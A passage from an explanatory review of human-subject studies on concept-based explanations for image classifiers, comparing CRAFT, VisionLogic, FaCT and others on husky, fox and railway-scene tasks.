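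However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of showing where concepts are. A map also shows which concepts are present in the photo, whereas the concepts-only version describes the whole class. Listing the concepts in each photo without marking their locations would separate the two effects. The husky result also doesn't show that CRAFT's maps are accurate, because a very coarse map is enough to tell snow from a dog.

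### Why the fox task is so hard

No method in the table helped people predict the model's answers for foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail here because they show only locations. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both species, the reader still doesn't know which property of the ears matters to the model. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task. The more similar the regions looked, the less useful the heatmaps were, and the regions for the two fox species looked very similar with every heatmap method.

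CRAFT is supposed to supply that missing information, but it did no better than the heatmaps, possibly because its concepts are too broad. A row of crops showing a kit fox's ears and another showing a red fox's ears may both look like "fox ears" to a layperson, and CRAFT's separate dictionaries for the two classes don't show how the ears differ.

The size of the contributions may also matter. Suppose ears, fur and snout add 10.1 to the "red fox" logit and 10.0 to the "kit fox" logit. A slightly paler coat could then reverse the answer, even though the photo would contain the same concepts. People probably could not learn to judge such close cases by eye from 15 examples.

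Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, considers another possibility, that the problem lies partly in the model. Even an accurate explanation may be hard to apply if the network doesn't reason as people do. The thesis therefore also describes training networks to imitate human explanations, which made them rely on more human-like strategies and raised their accuracy.

The gap of eight points isn't enough to conclude that CRAFT misled people about foxes. Only 22 people saw its explanations for this task, so the gap could be due to chance.

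### A rerun with a very different result

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the benchmark with 465 people from the recruitment site Prolific. They gave participants more examples (5, 10 and then 15) and replaced the leaves with otters and beavers, because the leaf photos were no longer available. They also tested their own method, VisionLogic.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
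|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

In a rerun of the husky task, people trained with CRAFT correctly predicted 61% of the model's answers, compared with 94% in the original study. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group without explanations, so the rerun found no sign that CRAFT helped, but it doesn't show that CRAFT did harm.

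The way Geng and colleagues displayed the concepts may explain part of the drop. To make the comparison fair, they drew boxes around the regions for all three concept methods, but CRAFT normally shows a heatmap. A box around snow that runs along the edges of a photo may enclose the dog too, which obscures the difference between snow and dog, the distinction that matters most in this task. Each team also had an interest in its own method doing well. We would need a study by a third group, with both boxes and heatmaps, to know which result is more accurate.

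The fox task was probably easier in the rerun. People without explanations correctly predicted 86% of the model's answers, compared with 60% in the original. That would be surprising if half of the answers were still wrong, so the rerun may have included fewer of the model's mistakes.

VisionLogic treats individual entries of the network's last activation as concepts. For each photo, it selects the few entries whose contributions are enough to reproduce the prediction. It then blurs larger and larger parts of the photo until a selected entry falls below its usual level for the class, and draws boxes around the blurred part. On the husky task, VisionLogic was significantly better than every alternative, including no explanation. On the otter and beaver task, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not significantly better than no explanation. People without explanations were already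 right 89% of the time on that task, so no method could have scored above 1.12.

The boxes are imprecise. In a separate test on a ResNet50, they typically covered 46% of the photo and lowered the chosen entry enough in 90% of cases, compared with 81% for randomly placed rectangles of about the same size. An explanation can apparently help people predict what a model will do even if it locates the evidence only roughly.

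In the rerun, individual scores in the CRAFT group on the husky task had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. If the original groups varied as much, the ten-point advantage of CRAFT with maps over CRAFT without them was about two standard errors. That is reasonable evidence that the maps helped, but a single study of 54 people is not enough to settle it.

### Ratings and what they leave out

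A simpler way to evaluate concepts is to ask people how clear they are. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did this for FaCT, their network with exact pixel contributions. They sampled 100 concepts from an early layer and 100 from a late one. Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable the concepts were on a five-point scale, based on the ten images that activated each concept most. They also rated 60 individual filters of the B-cos network, and these scored much lower.

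Some people rated each FaCT concept with pixel maps, and others rated it without them. The maps raised ratings on average, most of all for early-layer concepts, which gained about half a point. The larger gain is plausible because early layers respond to simple patterns. Ten photos that share an upward-facing curve may seem to have nothing in common until a map marks the curve. The rating for that concept rose by 2.5 points, and the rating for a plain-background concept rose by 3.

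The published comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or lower without maps, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Some of those concepts will have scored low because they happened to get strict raters, and would score higher with a second group even if the display stayed the same. Including the concepts that people already found clear would avoid this problem.

Even a reliable rating measures only an explanation's plausibility, or how much sense it seems to make, while its usefulness depends on what people can do with it. Suppose a "snow" concept has a perfect map and everyone rates it 5, but the classifier ignores snow when it separates huskies from wolves. A participant who trusted the concept would predict the classifier's answers incorrectly, and those errors would appear in the benchmark but not in the rating. People are also poor judges of their own understanding, as the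 overconfident answers about PCA's concepts in the ICE study showed.

Many recent studies still measure plausibility, though often with tasks instead of ratings. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people looked for intruders, chose further examples of a concept and named it in one or two words. Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people to match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and briefly describe each candidate, then compared the descriptions by computer. Ideally, different people describe the same concept in similar words and use different words for the other concepts of that class. Faking understanding is harder in these tasks than in ratings, but the tasks don't involve the model's prediction.

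Faithfulness scores can't replace user tests. Colin and colleagues found little relation between how useful heatmaps were to people and how well they scored on a pixel deletion test. Some of the heatmaps that the test rated most faithful were among the least useful. It is unknown whether the same holds for concepts, but the finding is a reason not to assume that FACE would help people more than CRAFT because of its high deletion scores, which were reported without a human study.

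People can predict a model's answers correctly and still be wrong about what it relies on. If snow and bare trees always appeared together in the test photos, someone who believed that the classifier relied on trees would predict its answers as well as someone who knew it relied on snow. The test would need some photos with only one of them to show which person was right.

### Do people notice when a model relies on the wrong thing?

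The husky result suggests that concepts can expose a bias, but other studies are less encouraging. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a synthetic dataset, in which the researchers controlled which features biased the model. People identified those features no better with concept-based explanations than with no explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to get a different answer, did not help either.

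People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a concept they can see clearly. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked 33 people to judge a simulated AI system that labelled railway scenes as dangerous or not. Each decision came with similar pictures that supposedly showed what the system had recognised. If the scene showed a person walking on the tracks, the pictures might show people doing various things there, which would suggest that the system had grasped the general danger. But participants rated these varied pictures as low as pictures in which everyone was doing the same wrong thing, such as standing. They gave higher ratings when every picture showed someone walking.

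*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) then tested whether people object when a system relies on something irrelevant. The 59 participants saw a scene the system had classified, along with five concept images. The system had supposedly used only the features that were the same in all five images. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the system had done its job.

| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied |
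|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants should have given lower ratings when the background stayed the same, because it had no bearing on the danger. They did not, even though an instruction video had warned that images which are too similar may mean the system won't cope with new situations. Only 5 of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones and 40 showed no clear preference. Varied distance suggested that the system had missed the most important feature, but even then participants gave higher ratings if the background matched.

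Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have ignored the background altogether because they answered the easier question of whether the features in the pictures matter for danger. The participants were not railway or AI experts, and the researchers had made the explanations by hand. The rating may also have combined people's judgments of the system's decision with their judgments of its reasons.

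The railway result may differ from CRAFT's husky result because the two studies presented the background differently. A crop of snow isolates the problem, whereas participants in the railway study had to notice that the same scenery recurred behind five people. The husky participants also saw the classifier make mistakes and had to predict its next answer. A follow-up study could show the railway participants the same person at the same distance in a new location and ask them to predict the system's decision.
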